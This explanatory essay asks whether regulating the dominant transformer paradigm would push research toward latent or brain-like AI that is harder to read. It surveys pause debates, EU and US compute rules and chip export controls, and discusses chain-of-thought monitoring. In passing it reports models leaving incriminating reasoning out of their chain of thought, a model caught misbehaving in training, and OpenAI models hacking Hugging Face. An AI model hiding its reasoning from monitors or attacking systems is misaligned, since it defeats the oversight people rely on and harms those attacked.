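# Whether restricting one AI paradigm redirects research toward less interpretable alternatives

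## What would it mean to restrict one AI paradigm?

An AI paradigm is a shared way of building AI systems that combines an architecture (the design of the computation), a training method, and hardware suited to both. Almost all the leading systems of 2026 belong to one paradigm, language models built on the transformer architecture. Developers train them on large clusters of specialised chips, first to predict text and then, by trial and reward, to reason in written steps. Governments that want to slow or control AI tend to base their rules on some feature of this paradigm, such as the computing power used in training. Some researchers fear that such rules would shift effort toward other kinds of AI that would be harder for people to read and check, leaving the world less safe than if there were no rule.

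The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from the economics of innovation. *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) defined a technological paradigm as "a 'model' and a 'pattern' of solution of selected technological problems", based on particular scientific principles and materials. Each paradigm also has its own firms, laboratories and public bodies. Engineers working within a paradigm make progress along what Dosi called a trajectory, and the paradigm limits how far that progress can go.

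*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) applied the idea to AI and named today's paradigm "Big Compute". The paradigm is based on the well-supported finding that models tend to perform better when they use more arithmetic, both in training and in use. The largest training runs are so expensive that few companies can pay for them, and they need data centres that are hard to hide, so regulators have only a small number of companies and data centres to track. Compute thresholds, which are rules that apply once training uses more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, depend on these conditions. Kembery warned that the conditions may not last, since smaller and more efficient models could acquire dangerous abilities below any such threshold.

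### How the dominant systems work

A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of layers of simple units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and training adjusts them. A transformer is a neural network for sequences such as text. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes how one produces a sentence. The software first splits the user's text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through the layers in order. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the earlier positions most relevant to it. The last layer produces a hidden state, another list of numbers, from which the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The model picks one, adds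 it to the text and repeats the computation until it produces a token that marks the end.

At the start of training, a model's weights are random and its output is gibberish. During pretraining, developers show the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and adjust the weights whenever it predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits the transformer because it can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. This fit between design and hardware is one reason to treat the two as parts of one paradigm. The report put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, based on evidence up to December 2025.

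The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward needs no human judge. Models also learn to reason at length this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn in training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. They do this in a chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers.

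That text helps the model get past a limit that researchers call depth, which is how much computation it can do in one pass through its layers. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares the chain of thought to the working a person jots down on a hard mathematics problem. The model writes an intermediate result, then reads it back as input and continues from there. Developers can read this text too, and Hashim recounts that OpenAI caught a model misbehaving during training by doing so.

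### The alternatives

Some rivals to this way of building AI alter one component of the transformer, and others have almost nothing in common with it.

The mildest changes concern attention, which is expensive on long texts. It compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear-attention models avoid this by folding everything they have read so far into a memory of fixed size. State-space models do much the same with an update rule that comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give its basic form:

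hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  rₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the memory and rₜ is what the layer reads out of it. The matrix A determines how much of the old memory persists, B adds the new input, and C extracts what the current step needs. The drawback is that the model can no longer look up an individual earlier token. These designs are no longer unusual. Of the eleven high-performing open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026, five mix linear-attention layers with some form of ordinary attention. One of them, Kimi K3, uses three linear-attention layers for every ordinary one. Anyone drafting a rule about "transformers" would have to decide whether it covers such hybrids.

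Text diffusion models start from a stretch of blanked-out or scrambled text and refine many positions at once over several passes, whereas standard language models produce one token per pass, from left to right. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) names Mercury as the first commercial text diffusion model, with speeds above 1,000 tokens a second for each user, and describes an open family from NVIDIA with up to 35 billion weights. The NVIDIA models can also write from left to right using the same weights.

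Latent reasoning, nicknamed neuralese, matters more to the argument about restrictions. A model reasons latently when it carries several steps of reasoning in internal vectors (lists of numbers like the hidden state) instead of in written words. In an early example, Coconut, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta took GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model with 124 million weights, and fed its hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. According to Quanta Magazine, Coconut and a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning both scored 98.8% on one logic test, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. Coconut scored higher on another logic test, 97% to 77.5%, and lower on elementary mathematics, 34% to 43%.

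A looped transformer achieves something similar by running the same layers several times before it produces each token. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes looping as separating a model's depth from its number of weights. Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland built a looped transformer with eight layers, of which the middle four could repeat. Running those four layers 25 times gives the model a depth of 104 layers (2 + 4 × 25 + 2) with no additional weights. The loop ended when its output stopped changing much between passes, and the model learned to use more passes on harder problems.

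Both were small research models, and Hao told Quanta Magazine that he did not expect the leading companies to follow soon because they would have to re-engineer so much. But in September 2026 The Information reported, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that a technique behind OpenAI's new model, Astra, would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source told the outlet that the technique was looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, according to Hashim, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

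Other candidates differ much more from large language models. Brain-like model-based reinforcement learning would not use pretraining on human text as its foundation. Such a system would learn a model of its surroundings from experience, use it to predict the result of each possible action, and choose by expected reward, with a division of labour loosely copied from the brain. Spiking networks imitate the brain at a lower level, with units that send brief pulses only when enough input has built up. Neuromorphic chips are hardware for running such networks, and their main attraction is low energy use.

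Finally, some systems are designed with readability as a requirement from the start. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, must express its input in human-named concepts before drawing a conclusion. Older symbolic systems, which follow rules that programmers wrote by hand, also belong in this group.

### Two ways of reading a model

The phrase "less interpretable" conflates two ways of understanding a model, and in practice one can work where the other doesn't. One is to read the model's chain of thought. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect its behaviour from this text. The other is interpretability in the strict sense, the study of a model's internal computations to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. Researchers try to match concepts or plans to patterns in the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes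 a particular input.

*What is neuralese?*, a blog post from September 2026, compares reading a model's chain of thought to interviewing someone for a high-stakes job, and interpretability to scanning their brain. The author thinks the scans do not work yet and that nobody would give up interviews for them, but concedes that a model can leave the important part out of its chain of thought. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI likewise reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading it.

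A new architecture can lose one kind of readability and keep the other. A state-space model still writes one token after another, and developers can train it to reason in English just as they train a transformer, so researchers can still read its reasoning as text. But they can no longer trace which earlier tokens the model used, because its memory blends them together. Nobody could read Coconut's intermediate steps as text, but its layers were those of GPT-2, which interpretability researchers had already studied closely. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same sort of analysis to looped models.

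Luke Zettlemoyer, who works on language processing at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that models which learn to reason from text learn patterns that people use. A model that reasons without words might work in ways that do not suit human thinking. Its activations would then be harder to understand, in addition to the loss of the chain of thought.

### Four links in the argument

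The claim that restricting the dominant paradigm would backfire needs four things to be true.

1. The rule binds. It changes what developers do. A threshold that nobody reaches, or that everybody evades, displaces nothing.
2. Effort moves instead of stopping. The researchers, money and chips that the rule frees go into other AI research, and not into other industries or into permitted work on smaller transformers.
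3. The effort moves to less readable systems, in at least one of the two senses above.
4. Existing safety methods fail on those systems, and badly enough to outweigh whatever safety the restriction bought, for example by slowing progress.

The argument needs all four links to hold, so moderate doubt about each adds up. If each link has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the whole argument has about a 24% chance. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A stricter rule makes the first link more secure, but it probably also produces more delay, which makes the fourth harder to establish.

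The third link varies the most, because some alternatives are more readable than today's models and others are less. Latent reasoning is less readable, but it is close to current methods. It can use the same text and chips, and Hao's team started from finished weights, so a developer under pressure could adopt it without starting again. Symbolic systems are much further off but more readable, at least while the set of rules stays small, because an inspector can look up the rule that produced a decision. Their obstacle is ability, since deep learning displaced them by succeeding at tasks that hand-written programs handled badly. Brain-like reinforcement learning is also distant, but it has no chain of thought unless somebody adds one. An alternative's distance from current methods therefore doesn't determine whether it would be easier or harder to read.

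The effect of a restriction depends largely on which feature it targets. Each extra pass through a looped transformer uses more computation, so a compute threshold gives developers no direct reason to use looping, although it does favour any design that gets more ability out of the same number of operations. A rule about GPUs would not cover neuromorphic chips. A rule that named transformers might well cover looped transformers but not pure state-space models, which could still write out their reasoning in plain English.

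## Why do some researchers expect a restriction to backfire?

The best-known argument comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, led a call to pause "giant AI experiments". Byrnes (2023) replied in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that the merits of a pause depend on what kind of system dangerous AI will be. He thought a pause on ever-larger training runs was probably good if dangerous AI will be a large language model, maybe good if it will belong to a wider family of systems around language models, and "probably counterproductive" if it will come from outside that family.

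### Byrnes's conditional argument

Written out as steps, the case for the last of those verdicts runs as follows.

1. AI that radically changes the world will come eventually. People are not ready to make it safe, so later is better than sooner.
2. It will come from algorithms that differ substantially from large language models.
3. That route currently lacks ideas more than scale. Given the right algorithms, a training run the size of GPT-4's, or a far smaller one, would be enough.
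4. Scaling and algorithmic research trade off against each other, so a limit on scaling speeds up algorithmic research.
5. A pause on large training runs therefore brings dangerous AI closer.

Byrnes supports the claim about scale by comparing AI hardware to the brain. He estimates that a human brain performs fewer operations per second than one good GPU and almost certainly has less memory than a thousand of them, so an algorithm as good as the brain's would not need a giant cluster. But the argument depends mostly on two other claims: that language models are the wrong route, and that limiting scaling speeds up the search for the right one.

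He barely defends the claim about language models because, he says, publishing his reasons could speed up the AI he fears if they are correct. The one reason he gives, in the comments, is that the brain relies on reinforcement learning far more centrally than language models do. In 2023 reinforcement learning was an optional final step in training those models. Developers now use it to teach them to reason, which weakens his argument somewhat, although the models still start from pretraining on human text.

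In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he basically stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau". He compared language models to the chess engine Stockfish, where each new version easily beats the last but none is going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things and always remain bad at others that matter more. This correction makes his view easier to defend but harder to test, because no list of new achievements can refute it unless somebody states in advance which abilities language models will never have. Byrnes came closest to doing so in the 2023 discussion, when he named flexible hierarchical planning as something people do well but nobody could get to work properly in AI.

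Byrnes thought a pause in scaling would probably speed up algorithmic research, but he did not have "great confidence" in this. In his view, giant training runs may distract researchers from looking for better algorithms. A cap on scaling would also make the frontier cheaper to reach, so more companies and a wider range of researchers would compete there, and they would have to compete on ideas. But he notes that a pause would also leave researchers with weaker AI assistants and companies with less profit to reinvest, and that people may find better algorithms only by doing many large runs and seeing what happens.

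He gave the assistants little weight, ranking them with ordinary programming tools, which now looks mistaken. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, allows that automated AI research could make algorithmic progress faster than it has been. If so, a cap that kept future assistants weaker would also slow the search for new paradigms, though researchers would keep the assistants they already have.

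The argument so far concerns only when dangerous AI arrives. The claim that it would also be harder to check requires a further premise, that systems outside the language-model family are less safe. Byrnes believes this too, but only mildly, saying he would be "slightly less concerned" if language models were enough to produce world-changing AI. He again points to reinforcement learning, which he thinks mostly makes a system less safe the more central it is.

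The argument depends on how likely the danger is to come from the alternative route, so someone could accept every step about that route and still want a pause. Suppose a pause would delay dangerous language models by two years and bring the alternative forward by six months. The pause would then lose time on average only if the chance that danger comes from the alternative is above 80%, since 0.8 × 6 months equals 0.2 × 24 months. Byrnes opposes the pause because he thinks language models are unlikely to be the route to dangerous AI, and someone less sure of that would not oppose it.

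The same premises could also support encouraging today's systems. If language models are fairly safe and can do the easier two-thirds of the economy's tasks, their commercial success would leave rival methods only the hardest tasks to profit from. That might deprive more dangerous approaches of funding. But commercial success also draws money and people into AI generally, and some of those people will do basic research.

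### Sudden jumps and loopholes

Nora Belrose, a researcher who has worked on interpretability, also argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, but her argument doesn't depend on language models failing. She expected that during a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, and some AI development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. She also expected progress to jump suddenly when the pause ended.

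She worried that a pause would limit the feedback alignment researchers get from trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She thought GPT-4 was already about as aligned as such a model could be. As evidence that researchers need this feedback, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had no general system to study and, in her judgment, produced theories that helped little and sometimes misled. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pause today would leave researchers with far stronger models than anyone had before 2020. One of Byrnes's commenters expected interpretability work alone to yield plenty of results on the models of 2023.

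Belrose was also optimistic about neural networks in general. Developers can read and change every number inside one, which nobody can do with a brain, and training relies on this access. Backpropagation calculates which direction to change each weight to most improve the model on a measure the developers choose. This access is much weaker than interpretability, because developers can compute how to adjust a weight without knowing what it represents. They have the same access to most other neural networks, including state-space models and looped transformers. Belrose's general case against a pause therefore gives little support to the fear that a restriction would push research toward less interpretable alternatives.

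She comes closest to that fear when she lists a pause's likely consequences. Labs operating legally would exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by using fewer weights more efficiently, which would distort research in ways that are hard to predict. The least careful researchers would go to work, perhaps remotely, for labs in countries without a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had a related fear about a partial pause that banned large training runs but did not restrict algorithms, hardware or post-training improvements. Companies might find new ways of scaling that the ban did not technically cover, and progress could then be much faster than without a ban. If everyone had shared his views, he would have paused scaling, AI chip production and significant algorithmic work together. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI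 through his wife, Anthropic's president.

The new method in Karnofsky's scenario might just be a way of splitting one large training run into many small ones, so it need not be a new paradigm or any harder to interpret. Despite the loophole, he thought that a US law capping training runs at the level of the best models at the time would probably be good, even if it did nothing about hardware or algorithms, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. He opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably overturn. He had low confidence in both judgments.

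### The overhang debate

An overhang is a stock of unused inputs, such as better chips, that builds up during a pause and allows rapid progress once the pause ends. Belrose calculated that if the price-performance of GPUs kept doubling every two and a half years, hardware alone would make AI systems run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. She argues that such a sudden jump would give developers less time to notice and fix faults as models became dangerous.

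In *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay drafted in August 2023, RobertM splits the objection into two claims. The first is that most alignment progress will come from studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that AI would rebound so fast after a pause that researchers would have less time to work on those models than if there were no pause. He sets the first claim aside and disputes the second, arguing that AI progress needs chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including skilled teams. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of these, and many advances have to come one after another, so money can't buy them all at once when the pause ends. He adds that researchers would lose much time only if the rebound took months to cover progress that would ordinarily have taken a couple of years.

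One reader replied that a three-year pause would allow three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, giving 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Better algorithms would multiply that by at least another 64, for a factor of 4,096. If the largest developers also doubled their budgets each year, the first big run after the pause would be about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it. RobertM objected that this assumes chip-makers' plans and labs' budgets would not change in response to lower demand. The reader answered that people would still buy chips for video games and for running existing models.

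The reader's sum leaves out the most important comparison, which is how far AI would have advanced without a pause. Chips and algorithms would have improved by at least as much, and by the reader's own account spending on the largest runs had been tripling each year. Three years of tripling would bring the factor to about 110,000. Even on assumptions that favour the overhang argument, AI after the pause is behind where it would otherwise have been. Progress just after the pause is more abrupt, which is a real drawback if the dangerous abilities appear during that jump, but it doesn't by itself make a pause worse than no pause. Applied consistently, the overhang argument would count against any precaution that takes time, including a company's decision to test a model for another month.

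This reply is weaker against the version of the argument that concerns the direction of research. One commenter observed that a cap on the largest training runs would shrink the lead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, giving newcomers a reason to catch up and to pursue directions the pause did not cover. Another said that a pause could turn research toward "a less-alignable type of first AGIs" (AGI means AI with general abilities like a person's). This commenter values language models because they follow instructions and do much of their thinking in text that people can read.

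The same commenter then gave two reasons for expecting the opposite. Developers who could not train new models might instead build agents out of existing ones. He considered this the best hope for alignment, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has defended a similar view. Continued progress on language models might also weaken the connection between what they compute and what they write, in which case a pause would preserve readability. A restriction could therefore help or backfire, depending on whether developers build on the models they have or look for different ones.

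### Have companies neglected the alternatives?

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) gives a different reason why a rule might redirect research. It reports a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a main contributor at the AI group Anima Labs. They spoke after OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the author thought a pause had become fairly likely. The hack also bears on Byrnes's argument. It doesn't show that language models could overpower humanity, but it makes them harder to treat as the safe branch, and Byrnes had already become less sure in 2023 that they were.

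According to antra, few people outside the leading labs work on new architectures or training methods at commercial scale, because "the market correctly prices in that frontier will get there first". A pause would give the researchers and investors who now stay out a chance of winning, and they could make progress with modest computing power. antra also thought that no government could restrict the training of new AI for more than three or four years before somebody defected, and that illegal labs would scatter across a black market.

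This mechanism does not depend on any limit to what language models can do. Byrnes expects a cap to speed up the development of algorithms that the field needs anyway, whereas antra expects it to change who is willing to fund research. One commenter doubted that secret projects were a major worry, because nobody can hide a data centre drawing several gigawatts. Another, who sided with antra, replied that work on new architectures would take billions of dollars and many megawatts, but not a data centre that large, so a developer could conceal it. Both may be right, since they are describing projects of different sizes.

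A more direct reply is that companies already pursue efficiency wherever it is profitable, so a better architecture that is worth looking for after a cap should have been worth looking for before it. RobertM is similarly sceptical of the redirection argument's implication that the big labs are doing obviously inefficient research and that governments would accidentally push them toward something better.

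The reply is a strong argument against the idea that whole fields of easy progress remain unexplored, but a weaker one against a modest shift in research. Researchers and chips are scarce, so a company that stops scaling has more of both to use elsewhere. However, a better algorithm is valuable partly because it can be run at enormous scale, which a cap would prevent. Economic reasoning alone can't show which effect is larger.

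In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that leading labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works. If it stopped working, he says, they would spend a few confused months trying proposals already "lying around" until one broke through. He was writing about technical limits, but a legal cap could affect a lab's choices in much the same way. A restriction might therefore quickly bring known but unused alternatives into use. Labs can also adopt such methods without a cap, as OpenAI reportedly did with looping in Astra.

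Alexander also estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive without a restriction, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something's expected remaining life grows with its age. In the form that fits his figures, the chance that a successor appears within t years to a paradigm that is a years old is t / (a + t). Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3 / 12, or 25%. This forecast is crude because it uses only the paradigm's age. If a successor is that likely anyway, a restriction would be responsible only for bringing it forward or changing what kind of system it is. A compute cap would also still limit a successor that needed a great deal of computing power, as Alexander expects, so the alternatives outside the cap would be ones that need little, like those Byrnes has in mind.

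Large experiments may matter to the search as well. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause if the pause takes away much of the work on AI and the computing power for experiments. He is nonetheless worried by how fast it moves now. He takes from Ho and colleagues (2024) the estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is close to the other estimates that Byrnes collects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the leading developer pauses and a rogue developer has a fraction s of its computing power. The rogue draws level after

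8 × log₂(1/s) months.

That is a little over two years with a tenth of the computing power and about four and a half with a hundredth. If the pause slowed algorithmic progress so that each halving took sixteen months, both times would double. Carlsmith concludes that compute limits might hold for at least a few years and perhaps "decently longer", but that unverifiable research could cause a decades-long pause to fail.

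These estimates measure how efficiently developers train language models, so they provide little evidence about how often someone invents a different kind of system. A rogue developer who caught up in this way might well do so with a model that still reasons in readable text. The calculation therefore supports Belrose's fear of underground work more than Byrnes's fear of a new paradigm.

### Could a move away from deep learning help?

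All these arguments depend on today's systems being the more manageable option. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think these systems are very dangerous, and Yudkowsky describes what is inside them as "giant inscrutable matrices". For years MIRI worked mostly outside deep learning, hoping to find a basis for AI that people could understand and align, but its leaders later conceded that the effort had failed. If deep learning is close to the least interpretable way to build AI, a rule that pushed research elsewhere might lead to systems that are easier to understand.

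One of Byrnes's commenters raised a milder form of this idea, asking why algorithms outside the language-model family should be assumed hard to control when nobody knows what they will look like. Byrnes answered that he expected the alternative to be brain-like, or at least to make reinforcement learning much more central, and that he had specific reasons to think that worse. His answer depends on that forecast, so someone who expects the next paradigm to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules has no reason to share his pessimism.

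A commenter on the 2026 exchange doubts that any paradigm would be readable. The commenter argues that a mind has to turn arrays of raw data, such as pixels or sound pressures, into probabilities over what it might be seeing or should do. It must do this by weighing and combining numbers, the commenter says, so every mind is an inscrutable matrix of some sort. This is plausible for perception but less convincing for deliberate reasoning, which people and computers can sometimes carry out in explicit steps that others can check.

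A cap on computing power favours efficient designs, so it would help interpretable alternatives only if they also happened to be efficient. As Carlsmith describes their position, Yudkowsky and Soares instead want an international halt to advanced AI development, and they would use the time to enhance human intelligence so that more capable people could work on alignment. Such a halt would have to cover the interpretable alternatives too.

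### Which disagreements are empirical?

Past growth in computing power offers some evidence on whether a cap on scaling would speed up other research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether algorithms would have improved more slowly without the build-out of data centres. The dispute about hidden projects concerns how much computing power is untracked. antra calls the amount "huge", while one reader guesses that the trackable amount is about a hundred times what nobody could ever track. Neither gives a count, but a survey of chip sales and data centres could narrow the disagreement.

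It is harder to learn whether language models are the route to the most dangerous AI. The answer will come eventually, but perhaps too late to inform a decision about a pause. Researchers can already study how interpretable some alternatives are by using small versions of looped or state-space models, but they can't do this for a brain-like system that nobody has built yet.

Part of the 2026 exchange is a dispute about values, which agreement about a pause's effects on research might not settle. antra would welcome some futures in which people have lost power to AI, provided that life and many kinds of minds survive, and thinks a pause makes good outcomes, including these, less likely. One reader replied that such a loss of power would probably mean that people were dead or soon would be, which he found unacceptable.

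## Which rules single out a paradigm, and what do they leave open?

The main AI rules in force in Europe and the United States are milder than the pauses Byrnes and his critics had in mind. None of them names the transformer or caps the size of a training run. Most require the developers of very large models to test and report on them. The strictest, American export controls, limit who may buy or rent advanced chips. But all of these rules depend on AI needing a great deal of computation on specialised hardware, as today's dominant systems happen to.

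Regulators have practical reasons to target compute. Large data centres are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that governments can also deny people access to chips, and that officials can count arithmetic operations. Algorithms and training data are much harder to control in these ways.

### Laws that count training operations

The European Union's AI Act has two thresholds, both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² and did not consider outputs, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* by the law firm Bird & Bird. Under the Commission's exceptions,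 a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however large its training run, but a model below the threshold can be if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Providers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

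The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the rules for general-purpose models already apply. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Act may also cover models that a company keeps in-house, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

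A looped transformer or a state-space model that writes text falls under the Act on the same terms as any other language model. The output test could matter more for a brain-like system that learns by reinforcement and produces actions, such as robot commands. Its developer could argue that the guidelines do not cover it, at least until it becomes general enough for the Commission to include it anyway.

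American state laws set a higher compute threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about these models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar, and its duties were due to begin on 1 January 2027. The bill that New York's legislature first passed also covered some models distilled from larger ones. Its drafters had noticed that developers could avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller model on a larger model's output.

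The federal government has moved away from such thresholds. A 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month the outgoing Biden administration had announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, a rule described in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

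### Controls on chips

What remains at the federal level is mostly about hardware. Export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The formula includes a factor of two because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,824. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score, so a designer cannot escape the controls by lowering precision.

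Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in another country. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, restricted such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the conditions. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule counts linked data centres together, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

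Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. If these ran at half their peak 8-bit speed, a customer using the whole allowance could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about five months. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than four years. The rule therefore makes the largest training runs impractical but leaves plenty of computing power for testing new architectures. This gives Chinese laboratories a reason to use less computing power, though they could do that and still build language models.

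BIS has loosened some of the controls. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of some chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie gives NVIDIA's H200 as an example. But in May BIS confirmed that its licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiaries need licences too, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

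| Rule | What it measures | What falls outside | Likely direction of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of a general-purpose model | Over 10²³ training operations, plus language output or images or video made from text | Narrow models, and perhaps systems that output actions | Specialised models, or agents that do not produce language |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ training operations | Smaller models, unless the Commission designates them | More efficient training, and more computation per answer |
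| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning, plus revenue for the heaviest duties | Smaller models and, for some duties, smaller companies | As above, or development by smaller companies |
| RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| US chip controls | Processing performance of each chip | Weaker chips, chips made outside US control, and hardware that does little dense arithmetic | Domestic or unusual chips, and methods that need fewer of them |
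| US remote-access rule | Total performance supplied to companies from listed countries | Up to about 760 H100s, and data centres that are not linked | Smaller runs, or training spread over separate sites |

### Is a compute threshold neutral?

Operations count the same toward a compute threshold whichever architecture performs them, but the threshold favours methods that need fewer of them. Suppose one method needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations to reach some ability and another needs 5 × 10²⁴. The EU's presumption covers only the first, even if both systems are equally dangerous. The second could be a brain-like system that nobody can interpret, but it could just as well be a transformer trained on better data.

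The threshold also doesn't count inference, the computation a finished model performs when someone uses it. A developer can stop training just below the threshold and let the model reason for longer on each answer. It can do this extra reasoning in written words or in internal vectors (latent reasoning), and a training threshold gives developers no reason to prefer either. A shortage of chips for inference might lead them to prefer latent reasoning, because it can take far fewer steps, as it did in Coconut.

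Distillation opens another gap because it lets a small model acquire some of a large model's abilities with much less computing power for training. Ansari lists it with fine-tuning and distributed training as ways to evade a threshold, and adds that regulators cannot independently check the computing power that developers report. However, a small model trained to imitate a large one's written reasoning is still a language model that reasons in text, so distillation weakens the threshold without making AI harder to interpret.

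Fine-tuning could do more damage to readability. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that limit is 2 × 10²⁵, twice the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Hao's team made Coconut from an already trained model, so a company might be able to turn a readable model into a latent reasoner while staying well under the limit. The original provider would still have obligations, but only for the model it had released.

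Better algorithms weaken every compute threshold over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, after three years a run of 10²⁵ operations achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ at the start. The largest training runs have also been doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Some researchers have proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. That would exempt models that have become ordinary, but it would also leave more room for powerful systems that need little training compute.

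### Duties and bans

A duty to report or test gives a developer much less reason to change paradigm than a cap does. The developer gains by switching only if compliance costs more than the switch. If a duty costs $10 million a year and developing a new architecture would cost $300 million in experiments and lost time, hardly any developer would switch to avoid the duty. If a cap instead forbids a model worth $5 billion, the same switch would pay, on average, as long as it had more than a 6% chance of producing an equally valuable system outside the cap, since 6% of $5 billion is $300 million.

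Testing duties might even favour readable systems. An EU provider has to assess and reduce its model's risks, and a readable chain of thought is easily obtained evidence of how the model behaves. But the duties, as the Commission summarises them, do not require one, so the effect would depend on how hard officials press a provider that cannot explain its model's behaviour.

The Commission can also turn a duty into a ban for a particular model by restricting its access to the market. Export controls work as a ban for any buyer that cannot get a licence, so they give Chinese developers a stronger reason to look for substitutes than SB 53 gives their American competitors. For most developers in Europe and the United States, the backfire argument applies mainly to proposals that would stop development, and much less to current law.

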